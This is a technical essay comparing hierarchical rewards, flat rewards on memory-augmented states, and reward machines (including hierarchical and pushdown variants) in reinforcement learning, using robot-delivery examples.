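Suppose the robot leaves the shelter empty-handed and can reach the depot through an east corridor or a west corridor of the same length. The designer wants it to go east when it is fetching food and west when it is fetching medicine, but the state doesn't show which errand it is on during the trip out. Let $R_E$ and $R_W$ be the discounted flat rewards along the east and west corridors. The robot arrives at the same place at the same time either way, so only these two numbers matter to the choice of corridor. The designer needs $R_E>R_W$ for food errands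 and $R_W>R_E$ for medicine errands, and no flat reward can satisfy both. With $r_L$, the designer can give a reward of 1 for entering the east corridor during "fetch food" and 1 for entering the west corridor during "fetch medicine".

The one-line proof works only if the corridors are equally long, which it does not state. Suppose one route to the depot takes three moves and starts in water, while the other takes five and stays dry. The designer wants the robot to take the dry route for medicine and the wet one for food. A flat reward could subtract 0.2 for entering the water and give 2 for picking up food but only 1 for picking up medicine. On a food errand, the wet route earns $-0.2+2\times0.9^3\approx1.26$ and the dry one $2\times0.9^5\approx1.18$. On a medicine errand, the wet route earns 0.53 and the dry one 0.59, so the robot chooses correctly on both errands. The rewards on the way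 to the depot are the same for both, but the larger reward for food makes arriving sooner worth the penalty for entering the water. A flat reward can therefore sometimes express a requirement that refers to the current option.

A flat reward can also meet many requirements that seem to need a hierarchical one. In iTHOR, a simulated household, Qian and colleagues had an agent carry apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It had to keep away from a stool when fetching or placing an egg, but not when handling apples. A flat penalty for being near the stool satisfies this instruction because the agent is allowed to avoid the stool with apples too. An agent trained with their hand-written flat reward avoided the stool completely and earned as much task reward on average as one trained with their hand-written hierarchical reward. The instruction would need $r_L$ if the designer wanted the agent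 to pass near the stool with apples, or if the detour substantially reduced task reward.

Sometimes the subtask can be inferred from the state. In Rescue World, the robot should avoid danger zones while delivering something. Qian and colleagues note that the state shows whether the robot is carrying anything, so a flat reward can express this rule too.

### How much the pair adds

The two properties correctly limit the claim to "certain specifications" that flat rewards cannot express. With the missing steps filled in, they establish that in some environments, with some sets of options, a pair $(r_H,r_L)$ induces a preference that no reward on the same states and actions can induce. They do not establish this for every environment or for every instruction that mentions subtasks.

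Qian and colleagues go further and say that flat rewards cannot, even in principle, capture all their specifications for iTHOR and Rescue World. One of these is that the iTHOR agent should alternate between apples and eggs. There are two of each. Once one apple and one egg are in the sink, either could have come last, so two different histories can lead to the same state (provided the agent is standing in the same spot). No flat reward ranks both alternating orders above both of the orders that break the alternation at this point. But a flat reward can favor the specific order apple, egg, apple, egg, because the contents of the sink always show which step comes next. That order alternates perfectly, and the reward design problem requires only one good policy, so the flat reward succeeds by that standard.

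The pair has limits of the same kind, since $r_H$ does not depend on any option before the previous one. Suppose staff keep refilling the depot and the designer wants two crates of food delivered, then one of medicine, repeatedly. After both the first and the second crate of food, the previous option is "deliver food" and the state is the same, so $r_H$ is the same. The argument about $U$ applies again with $(o^-,s)$ in place of $s$. The designer can solve this particular problem by adding an option, "deliver two crates of food", so what a pair can express depends on how she divides up the task.

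Both proofs compare the pair with flat rewards on the environment's original states. An agent that chooses options with $\pi_H(o\mid o^-,s)$ already records $o^-$, and a flat reward defined on $(o^-,s)$ could differ between the two ways of reaching $s^*$. Singh and colleagues' 2009 definition allows such a reward, because it makes reward a function of the agent's state, and what that state contains can depend on how the agent is built.

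## The reply that a flat reward suffices when the state holds enough memory

Properties 1 and 2 compare hierarchical rewards with flat rewards on a fixed set of states. A defender of flat rewards can reply that the states are missing information. If the right reward depends on what the robot delivered last, then the state should include the last delivery, and an ordinary scalar reward can then depend on it.

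This reply draws on a broader view, the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that one can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis began as a way to organize thinking about goals and never deserved to be treated as dogma. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) turned the hypothesis into a theorem that identifies exactly which goals it covers.

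### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preference does not refer to any environment. A designer prefers one policy to another if, from some point in time onwards, she always prefers the distribution of histories it produces. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk. For any distributions $A$, $B$ and $C$:

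- Completeness: the designer prefers $A$, prefers $B$, or is indifferent. She can't call them incomparable.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: if she prefers $A$ to $B$, she also prefers a coin toss between $A$ and $C$ to the same coin toss between $B$ and $C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$ in her ranking, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

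Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ on histories has an expected value that ranks distributions in the same order. This is already enough for a scalar reward. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next observation and action, let

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward equals the utility of the whole history, up to a constant. The drawback is that the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

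The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes that dependence. Write $t\cdot A$ for the distribution $A$ with $t$ placed in front of every history. Each $t$ must have a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that the designer is indifferent between two mixtures, whatever $A$ and $B$ are:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

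When $\gamma(t)=1$, each side is a fair coin toss between $A$ and $B$ in which one of the two has to wait for $t$, and the designer must not care which one waits. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big].$$

Placing $t$ in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse their order. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes $u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(A)$, where $r(t)=u(t)$. This has the same form as a Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward $r(t)$ and discount $\gamma(t)$ represent it. The discount may vary between transitions, which allows more goals than a fixed $\gamma$ would.

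### A past that reverses the ranking of futures

Suppose again that the designer wants food to follow food and medicine to follow medicine. Let $F$ and $M$ be the two deliveries, each treated as a single transition. She prefers $F\cdot F$ to $F\cdot M$, which requires $u(F)>u(M)$, but she also prefers $M\cdot M$ to $M\cdot F$, which requires $u(M)>u(F)$. Her goal satisfies the first four axioms, because a utility of 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest represents it, but it breaks the fifth.

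The robot in the two-lane corridor fails for the same reason, since the lane it took on the way out reverses the ranking of lanes on the way back. Bowling and colleagues also attribute this type of counterexample to the fifth axiom. Their short argument considers only one choice of first action, but deriving the contradiction requires considering both.

Even if a goal violates the axiom, a flat reward can still express it in a particular environment. The axiom covers every conceivable history, so a reward that satisfies it ranks histories correctly in any environment. Abel and colleagues require less because they let the designer choose a new reward for each environment.

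### Adding the memory to the state

In the corridor, a flat reward is enough if the state also records which lane the robot used last. The robot then gets a reward of 1 each time it uses the same lane again. With $\gamma=0.9$, always going north earns $0.9+0.9^2+\dots=9$, always going south also earns 9, and the two mismatched policies earn 0. The extra information is needed only to compute the reward, since the robot can follow either good policy without memory.

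The general construction works whenever some memory $u$ holds everything about the past that affects the reward, and a rule $\delta$ updates that memory after each transition. The new state is the pair $(s,u)$, and the new transition probabilities are

$$P'\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta(u,s,a,s'),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward now depends only on the pair and the latest transition, so it is Markov. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the internal state of a finite automaton as $u$. They observe that any policy on the pairs earns the same expected return under the automaton description of the task as under the ordinary MDP description. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that standard learning algorithms can then handle a reward they otherwise could not.

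Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give a recent version of the result in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. They translate formulas of temporal logic into monitors, which are automata that reward the agent according to how well, on a scale from 0 to 1, it satisfies a formula. They prove that an optimal policy need depend only on the environment's state $s$ and the monitor's state $q$. The proof matches each trajectory in the original process with one in the process enlarged with the monitor's state that has the same probabilities and rewards, so matching policies have equal value.

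As written, the theorem leaves the monitors' registers out of the state. These registers hold numbers that the reward depends on, such as the lowest score so far. In one of Adalat and Belardinelli's examples, an agent has to keep a pole balanced on a cart, and the reward for balance depends on the worst moment so far. Two runs can therefore reach the same $q$ and $s$ but receive different rewards. The argument works once the state includes the registers.

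The memory must also capture anything the observation hides that affects what will happen next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies the construction to agents that observe only part of the environment, on the basis that adding the exact state of the reward automaton to the observation makes the problem Markov. This is true only if the automaton state also captures that hidden information. A robot that remembers its last delivery can predict its reward, but if it can't tell two corridors apart, it still doesn't know where its next step will lead.

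### What the memory costs

If the memory can take $|U|$ values, the number of states grows from $|S|$ to as many as $|S|\,|U|$. A table of action values grows by the same factor, and the agent has to learn about each copy of a state separately unless its algorithm shares experience between them. Recording which of two kinds of delivery came last roughly doubles the table. The increase can be smaller for a neural network. Qian and colleagues describe each state of Rescue World with 407 numbers, and the agent has four options, so recording the last option it chose adds only a few inputs.

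Recording the whole history requires far more states. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the number as up to the order of $(|S|+|A|)^H$ for histories of length $H$. With ten original states, four actions and $H=10$, that expression is about 290 billion.

Most tasks don't need the whole history. The 2023 paper considers a designer who combines objectives with different discount factors, so their relative weights change over time. Adding one number per objective to the state is enough to make the reward Markov. For example, if one objective has a discount factor of 0.9, another has 0.8, and the combination uses 0.9, the second objective's weight shrinks by a factor of $0.8/0.9$ at each step, to about 31% of its initial value after ten steps. The state needs only this current weight added to it, but the weight is a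 real number, so the enlarged state space may be infinite.

The size of the memory can also be easy to understate. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of states in their monitors grows only linearly with the length of the formula, but this number excludes the values the monitors' registers can hold. If a reward depends on a count with no upper limit, no finite memory is enough.

### Goals that memory does not repair

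A larger state can repair a violation of the fifth axiom, but not violations of the other four. One of Bowling and colleagues' examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of violation. The environment first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total with low variance, so suppose she scores each policy by its mean total minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores $1.5-4\times0.25=0.5$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The best policy therefore depends on the first reward.

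Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. A flat reward can make this policy optimal once the state includes the first reward. But the designer's full ranking also breaks independence. She prefers a certain total of 1, which scores 1, to a fair coin toss between 1 and 2, which scores 0.5. If each option is replaced half the time with a certain total of 2, her preference reverses. The first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 2, which scores 0.5, while the second gives 2 three-quarters of the time and scores $1.75-4\times0.1875=1$. No expected sum of scalar rewards can produce that ranking, however much the state includes. $r_H$ can't produce it either, because the agent also maximizes the expected total of $r_H$.

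Completeness raises a similar problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis restricts us to goals with no incomparable or incommensurable values. The theorem therefore excludes the goal of a designer who thinks justice and mercy cannot be ranked against each other. Strict priorities between rewards can break continuity. None of these cases involves subtasks, so they don't support Properties 1 and 2.

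### Properties 1 and 2 on a larger state

For Property 1, let the state be $x=(o^-,s)$ and define

$$r(x,o)=r_H(o^-,s,o).$$

The left-hand side is an ordinary scalar reward on states and choices, and the right-hand side is the high-level reward. To prove that the upper level is an SMDP, Qian and colleagues already define its states as pairs of a previous option and an environment state. Their high-level reward is Markov on these pairs.

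A robot with no options can use the same memory. On some mornings, it starts by putting down a leftover crate and should then fetch one of the same kind. We can add the kind of the last delivery to the state and give a flat bonus of 0.5 for picking up a matching crate while both kinds remain at the depot. The robot collects the bonus at step 4, where its discounted value is $0.5\times0.9^4\approx0.33$. Always matching returns 1.94, matching on half the mornings returns 1.78, and never matching returns 1.62. The acceptable policy now has the highest return, which no reward on the original states could achieve.

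Property 2 can be handled the same way, by adding the current option to the state instead of the previous one. On the state $(s,o)$, the low-level reward becomes $r((s,o),a)=r_L(s,o,a)$. An ordinary reward table can then express the rule about the east and west corridors.

Each half of the pair is therefore a flat reward on some larger state. The agent still maximizes the two halves separately, so combining them into one reward might change the policy, but the proofs of the two properties don't use that difference.

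### When the state already reveals the subtask

Sometimes the designer doesn't have to add anything. Suppose that whenever the robot chooses an option in state $s$, the state itself determines the previous option, so that $o^-=g(s)$ for some function $g$. Then

$$r_H(o^-,s,o)=r_H(g(s),s,o),$$

and the right-hand side depends only on $s$ and $o$. Similarly, if the state determines the current option through a function $f$, then $r_L(s,o,a)=r_L(s,f(s),a)$, which is a flat reward on the original states. The state only has to reveal distinctions that affect the reward. If two previous options lead to the same state and $r_H$ treats them alike there, it doesn't matter that the state can't tell them apart.

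A flat reward attaches to a primitive action, not to the choice of an option. To reproduce $r_H$, it therefore also needs some action during the new subtask to identify that subtask while the state still shows what came before. In the simulated kitchen, cutting an onion identifies the subtask, and the vegetables already cut show what the agent has done. The depot's stock also shows what the agent has done if nobody refills it.

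So a pair $(r_H,r_L)$ can express more than a flat reward only if the state hides a subtask that matters to the reward. The designer's ranking of what to do next must also reverse depending on the hidden subtask, and there must be no other feature of the environment that lets a flat reward produce the intended behavior, as the difference in route lengths did for the flooded passage. These conditions depend on how the designer defines the state, so two engineers who model the same depot could reach opposite answers.

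### One option of memory

The argument against flat rewards also applies to $r_H$, which is why $r_H$ could not express the rule of two crates of food and then one of medicine. A high-level reward that depends on the last two options can express that rule, but other tasks require the last three. Qian and colleagues' claim that hierarchical rewards are strictly more expressive is therefore true only when they are compared with flat rewards defined on the original states. A flat reward on $(o^-,s)$ is as expressive as $r_H$, and a flat reward on the last two options and $s$ is more expressive than $r_H$.

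Keeping a list of the last $k$ options multiplies the number of states by up to $|O|^k$, which is often wasteful. Suppose the reward must enforce a pattern of nine crates of food and then one of medicine. A list of the last nine deliveries has $2^9=512$ possible values, but a counter of food deliveries since the last medicine needs only ten.

### Designers who cannot change the state

Proponents of hierarchical rewards can answer that a designer often can't change the state. She may be working with a finished simulator, or a robot whose perception system somebody else built. Abel and colleagues leave open what happens when the designer doesn't know how the agent represents the state.

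Bowling and colleagues offer a partial solution. In a second version of their theorem, the designer may observe more than the agent does, and she computes the rewards and sends them to the agent. She can track the past with a finite automaton, so the reward can depend on history without any change to the agent's state. This might be enough in the corridor, because both good policies work without memory. But a robot that has to alternate between food and medicine still needs a memory of its own. If it can't tell which it delivered last, its rewards will seem to vary at random and it won't be able to follow the rule.

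A hierarchical agent already has a record of the previous option, $o^-$, because its high-level policy takes it as an input. A designer who can pass $o^-$ to $r_H$ can therefore pass it to any other scalar reward. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, a rule about the code prevented this. A language model wrote the reward functions. A flat reward function received the state and the action, and a high-level one also received the previous option. The prompts told the model not to store variables between calls, so the flat reward couldn't keep its own record. The experiments therefore compare rewards that differ in the information they receive as well as in their structure.

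### Rules about intention

The case for hierarchical rewards is stronger for Property 2, because a rule about the current subtask may concern what the robot is trying to do, and a record of past events shows only what it has done. Suppose the robot twice walks towards the depot with empty hands, once to fetch food and once to fetch medicine, and makes exactly the same moves. If goals are preferences over the robot's observations and actions, as in the first version of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the two walks are the same history so far and no preference can distinguish them. The designer has to be able to observe the option itself. Qian and colleagues met this difficulty in their simulated household, where it was often impossible to tell from the state alone whether the agent was on its way to handle an egg.

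Often the crate the robot picks up shows which errand it was on, so the designer can wait until then to give the reward. She adds the corridor it used to the state and gives a reward of 1 for picking up food after using the east corridor, or medicine after using the west one. This flat reward doesn't refer to options. It differs from a rule about intention only if the robot turns back before it reaches the depot or changes its errand on the way, because only the rule about intention covers those unfinished trips.

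Observing the option also has a weakness, because an option's name may not match what the agent then does. An agent free to choose its labels might select "fetch food", collect the reward for using the east corridor, and then pick up medicine. Qian and colleagues guard against this with pseudo-rewards that train each option to complete its subtask. A low-level reward can enforce a rule about intention only to the extent that this training succeeds.

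## Automata that call other automata: the same tasks in a shorter description

An agent that picks its own options can pick a misleading one. A reward machine avoids this problem because events in the environment change its state, whatever option the agent has selected. However, it can't reward intentions that don't show up as events.

Letting reward machines call one another can make the description of a task much shorter. But if no machine can call itself, directly or through other machines, they can't express any task that one machine couldn't express alone.

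### One machine and a short run

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines a reward machine as a tuple $\langle U,u_0,\delta_u,\delta_r\rangle$. $U$ is a finite set of internal states and $u_0$ is the initial state. At each time step, a separate labelling function outputs a label, which is the set of high-level events that have just occurred. The transition function $\delta_u$ maps the current internal state and the label to the next internal state, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward.

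In the general definition of a reward machine, $\delta_r$ outputs a reward function over environment states and actions, so the machine switches between flat rewards as events occur. In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r$ outputs only a number.

The high-level reward $r_H$ could not express the rule "deliver two crates of food, then one of medicine, and repeat", but a simple reward machine can do so with three states. The states $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ record how many crates of food the robot has delivered in the current round. Delivering medicine in $u_2$ earns a reward of 1 and starts a new round. Any delivery out of order also starts a new round but earns nothing. If the robot delivers nothing, the machine stays in the same state.

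| Event | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| food delivered | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| none | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| food delivered | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| medicine delivered | $u_2$ | $u_0$ | 1 |
| food delivered | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| medicine delivered | $u_1$ | $u_0$ | 0 |

The robot delivers medicine twice but earns a reward only once, even if it takes the same action in the same environment state both times. The reward is an ordinary Markov reward when the agent's state includes the machine's internal state.

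### What a finite machine can tell apart

A reward machine has the same limits as any finite automaton. It can distinguish histories only by whether they match a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. These patterns can describe many tasks. In an office example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine rewards the agent for bringing coffee to a desk only if it has not stepped on a decoration on the way. A reward machine can also count up to a fixed limit, with one internal state for each value of the count, but it cannot count without a limit.

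*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that reward machines are less expressive than linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, because they cannot specify properties of infinite sequences. Toro Icarte and colleagues do allow reward machines without terminal states, which can run forever and keep issuing rewards. But each reward depends on the finite history so far, which cannot determine whether the robot will return to the depot infinitely often.

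The rewards a machine can express also depend on its labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a machine with one state can express any Markov reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) object that reward machines can't represent even Markov tasks without a suitable labelling function. The claims are compatible because Krug and Neider are discussing simple machines. If arriving at the shelter produces no label, a simple machine can't reward it, but a general machine can output a reward function that depends on the environment state.

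Krug and Neider's own machines test numerical conditions on the state directly, such as whether the robot's horizontal position lies between 3 and 5. If the set of labels is fixed, such a machine can express more than an ordinary one. But each machine contains only finitely many conditions, so a designer who can write the labelling function could define one event for each, and an ordinary simple machine could then issue the same rewards. In practice, testing the state directly removes the need to write that function, so the method works with standard simulators that output only a state and a reward.

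Noisy rewards also require a new kind of machine. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum, and takes the metal to a market where prices fluctuate. An ordinary reward machine can only output a fixed reward for each metal, so the paper uses a stochastic reward machine, whose output is a probability distribution that the environment draws the reward from.

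Random rewards don't let the designer express any more tasks, at least when the agent maximizes expected return. The paper proves that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards agree after every sequence of labels. The designer can therefore replace each reward distribution with its average and get an ordinary machine. Every policy keeps the same value, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The noise matters more when an agent has to infer the machine from observed rewards, because the agent may add states to explain random variation.

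### Machines that call machines

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let a transition in one machine call another. A hierarchy is a finite set of machines, one of which is the root. A machine finishes when it reaches an accepting state, and control returns to the machine that called it. A machine may also have rejecting states, which make the whole task fail. In the version for which they write out the proofs, the agent earns 1 when the root accepts and 0 at every other step.

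(Their abbreviation for a hierarchy, HRM, is unfortunately also Toro Icarte and colleagues' name for a way of training options on a single machine.)

Suppose the robot has to make two deliveries. A machine called Deliver has states $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. It moves from $d_0$ to $d_1$ when the robot picks up a crate, and from $d_1$ to its accepting state $d_2$ when the robot puts the crate down at the shelter. The root, Pair, has states $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. It calls Deliver twice, first to get from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and then to get from $p_1$ to its accepting state $p_2$.

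A call can have a condition, known as its context. Suppose the context of Pair's first call is that no flood alarm is sounding. If the robot picks up a crate during an alarm, the call does not start and Pair stays in $p_0$. The context applies only at the moment of the call, so an alarm that starts when the robot is halfway to the shelter does not affect the call.

While Deliver runs, a call stack records where to resume in Pair. The table follows the hierarchy through two deliveries with no alarm.

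| Event | Current machine and state | Call stack | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Pair, $p_0$ | empty | |
| crate picked up | Deliver, $d_1$ | return to $p_1$ | 0 |
| crate put down | Pair, $p_1$ | empty | 0 |
| crate picked up | Deliver, $d_1$ | return to $p_2$ | 0 |
| crate put down | Pair, $p_2$ | empty | 1 |

Deliver is in state $d_1$ on both trips, and only the stack distinguishes them. Pair stays in $p_0$ until the robot picks something up, because a call starts only when the label satisfies both the call's context and the first transition of the called machine. If the called machine begins with a call, the label must also satisfy that call's context, and so on down to a transition that involves only events.

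Contexts also prevent ambiguity. In one of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' tasks, the agent makes a book from paper and leather, and may make either material first. A single label could contain the first event for both materials, so both calls could start at once. To prevent this, the call for paper has a context that rules out the first event for leather.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that no machine calls itself, whether directly or through other machines. Each machine then appears on the stack at most once, so the number of possible stacks is finite. Without this assumption, the stack could grow without limit. A reward machine with an unbounded stack can encode strictly more tasks than an ordinary one, according to *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

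### Flattening two levels into one

Theorem 3.6 in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* states that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, meaning one that makes no calls. Two descriptions are equivalent if, for every sequence of labels, both accept, both reject, or neither does either. The proof gives a procedure that replaces each call with a copy of the machine it calls. For Pair and Deliver, it works as follows:

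1. Start with Pair's three states, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$.
2. Replace the call between $p_0$ and $p_1$ with a copy of Deliver. Since $p_0$ can stand in for Deliver's initial state and $p_1$ for its accepting state, the only new state is a copy of $d_1$, which we can name $x$. The machine moves from $p_0$ to $x$ if the robot picks up a crate and no alarm is sounding. It moves from $x$ to $p_1$ when the robot puts the crate down.
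3. Replace the call between $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the same way, with a new copy of $d_1$ named $y$. This call has no context, so picking up a crate is enough to move from $p_1$ to $y$.

The result is a chain of five states:

$$p_0\to x\to p_1\to y\to p_2.$$

The flat machine needs separate states $x$ and $y$ because, with one state for both trips, nothing would determine whether putting down a crate should lead to $p_1$ or $p_2$. In the hierarchy, the stack determines this. The general proof likewise matches each combination of machine, state and stack to one state of the flat machine, and the same label moves both to matching positions. The procedure also copies any rejecting states of the called machine.

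Flattening is more complicated when a called machine can return to its initial state. Suppose Deliver goes back to $d_0$ if the robot drops the crate. In the flat machine, $p_0$ stands in for $d_0$, so after a drop the robot would have to wait for the alarm to stop before its next pick-up counted. The hierarchy doesn't require this wait, because the call has already started. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues fix this mismatch by adding a second version of $d_0$ to Deliver before flattening. Transitions back to the start lead to this new state, which has the same outgoing transitions as $d_0$, but the context is never added to them.

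For taller hierarchies, the procedure starts at the bottom and flattens two levels at a time until it reaches the root. It always finishes because no machine calls itself. The proof covers only the case where the agent receives a reward of 1 when the root accepts, though Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say the proof could be adapted to other rewards.

Since the hierarchy and the flat machine give the same rewards on every run, they rank all policies the same way. Conversely, any flat machine is a hierarchy with one level. The two formalisms therefore express the same tasks when they use the same labels.

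### Thirty states or a thousand

The flat machine's number of states and transitions can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy, which is the number of levels of machines from the root down (Theorem 3.7). The proof is an example in which the bottom machine accepts after event $a$ and then event $b$, and every machine above it calls the machine below twice in a row, as Pair calls Deliver. Each machine has three states, so a hierarchy of height $h$ has $3h$ states.

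Let $n_i$ be the number of states after flattening the machine at level $i$. That machine has three states of its own. Each of its two calls then adds all the states of the flattened machine below, except the initial and accepting ones:

$$n_i=3+2(n_{i-1}-2)=2n_{i-1}-1.$$

Since $n_1=3$, this gives $n_i=2^i+1$. In the robot's case, the third level requires four deliveries, the fourth requires eight, and the tenth requires 512, which consist of 1,024 events.

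| Height | States in the hierarchy | States in the flat machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,048,577 |

The hierarchy has fewer states than the flat machine only from the fourth level on. After that, each new level adds three states to the hierarchy and roughly doubles the number of states in the flat machine.

A flattening procedure can produce more states than necessary, so a large result doesn't prove that every equivalent flat machine is large. For the book task, the procedure produces duplicate states that can be merged. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues argue that the chain has no states to merge because each state has at most one transition leading into it. One can also show directly that no smaller flat machine would work. After 301 correct events, the remaining 723 complete the task, but the same 723 events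 don't complete it after only 300, so the machine must be in different states at these two points. The same is true of any two points in the sequence, so a flat machine needs a state for every count from 0 to 1,024.

### The saving comes from reuse

Height alone doesn't make a hierarchy shorter than its flat equivalent. Suppose each machine has two states and makes a single call to the machine below. Ten levels need 20 states, but the flat machine needs two, because each level only passes control to the next.

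Making two calls per machine doesn't shorten the description either if every call goes to a different machine. If the robot still makes 512 deliveries but each has its own rules, the designer has to write a separate machine for each delivery, each pair, each pair of pairs, and so on. This takes 1,023 machines with three states each, or 3,069 states in total, while the flat machine still has 1,025.

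As a rule of thumb, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider a hierarchy worthwhile if the machines at one level make more calls than there are machines at the level below. Their exponential example meets this condition, with two calls to one machine. The rule is only approximate, because Pair and Deliver also meet the condition but have six states in total, while the flat version has five.

Their own tasks are far from the extreme case. They mostly use a grid world where the agent gathers materials and makes things, and the tallest hierarchy, for baking a cake, has four levels. Getting a bucket of milk takes three events in sequence, so a flat machine needs four states. Splitting off "make a bucket" as a separate machine brings the total to six. For this task alone the hierarchy is longer, but the cake also needs a bucket of milk, and the designer doesn't have to describe it again. Much of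 the practical benefit may come from this kind of sharing between tasks. (Hierarchies can also be quicker to learn, which is a separate advantage from being short.)

A shorter description doesn't reduce the memory needed to make the reward Markov. In the ten-level hierarchy, the robot can be in the first or second half of the work at each level, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ unfinished positions and one finished position, as many as in the flat machine. Adding the full position, including the stack, to the environment state can multiply the number of states by 1,025 under either description. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoid learning one huge table by training a policy for each call with a semi-Markov form of Q-learning, which changes the learning algorithm but leaves the reward unchanged.

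A short program could also describe this task without calls or any other hierarchy. It would count the events from 0 to 1,024, requiring a pick-up when the count is even and a delivery when it is odd. The count would still take the same 1,025 values.

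## Rewards that need unbounded memory: recursion, stacks and counters

One can flatten any hierarchy of reward machines as long as no machine calls itself. With recursion, the call stack has no maximum height, and the machines can describe some tasks that no finite machine can.

Suppose the robot collects soil samples and puts them in a large shared bin. It then carries samples from the bin to a laboratory, one at a time, and signals when it has finished. The designer wants it to deliver exactly as many samples as it added, whatever that number is. The bin always holds plenty of samples. The state includes where the robot is and whether it is carrying something, but not how many samples it has collected or delivered.

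### Why no finite machine is enough

Suppose a reward machine with $m$ states could express this task. After each of the first $m+1$ samples the robot adds, the machine is in one of its $m$ states, so it must be in the same state after two different numbers of samples, $i$ and $j$. The environment state is also the same at both points, so the same behaviour from either point earns the same rewards.

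As with Property 1, however, the designer needs opposite rankings of the same two behaviours. Delivering $i$ samples must beat delivering $j$ if the robot collected $i$, and the reverse must hold if it collected $j$. The rewards from the collecting phase don't affect either ranking, because they are the same on both sides of each comparison. Any finite reward machine must be in the same state for two different numbers of collected samples, so none can express the task for every number. The proof also covers machines that output reward functions instead of numerical rewards.

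The result holds only if the number of samples has no upper limit. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, state without proof that in a similar task a reward machine exists for any given number, but no single machine works for every number. If the robot never collects more than $B$ samples, about $2B$ states are enough, one for each number collected so far and one for each number still to deliver.

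If episodes have a fixed length, a finite machine can always represent the reward by using a separate state for every possible sequence of labels, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length.

### A machine that calls itself

A recursive machine, Batch, needs only four states for the bin task, apart from a root that calls it and waits for the signal. Batch moves from $b_0$ to $b_1$ when the robot adds a sample. If the next event is a delivery, it accepts. If the robot adds another sample instead, Batch calls a new copy of itself, and when that copy finishes, the caller waits in $b_2$ for one more delivery. Each sample after the first adds a call to the stack, and each call has to end with its own delivery.

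The flattening procedure never finishes on Batch, because every copy contains another call to Batch.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward machine a stack directly. Besides the usual states and events, the machine has a finite set of stack symbols, one of which is on the stack at the start. Its rules are

$$\delta_u(u,\sigma,z)=(u',\zeta),\qquad \delta_r(u,\sigma,z)=r,$$

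where $u$ is the current state, $\sigma$ is the event and $z$ is the top symbol. The machine moves to $u'$, replaces $z$ with the string $\zeta$ and issues the reward $r$. An empty $\zeta$ removes the top symbol, and a longer one adds symbols. The machine may also move without reading an event, but only where it has no other move available.

For the bin task, the stack can hold one mark • per sample above a bottom symbol #. The machine is in $u_0$ while the robot collects and in $u_1$ while it delivers.

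| Event | State after | Stack after, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $u_0$ | # | |
| sample added | $u_0$ | • # | 0 |
| sample added | $u_0$ | • • # | 0 |
| sample delivered | $u_1$ | • # | 0 |
| sample delivered | $u_1$ | # | 0 |
| finished | $u_2$ | # | 1 |

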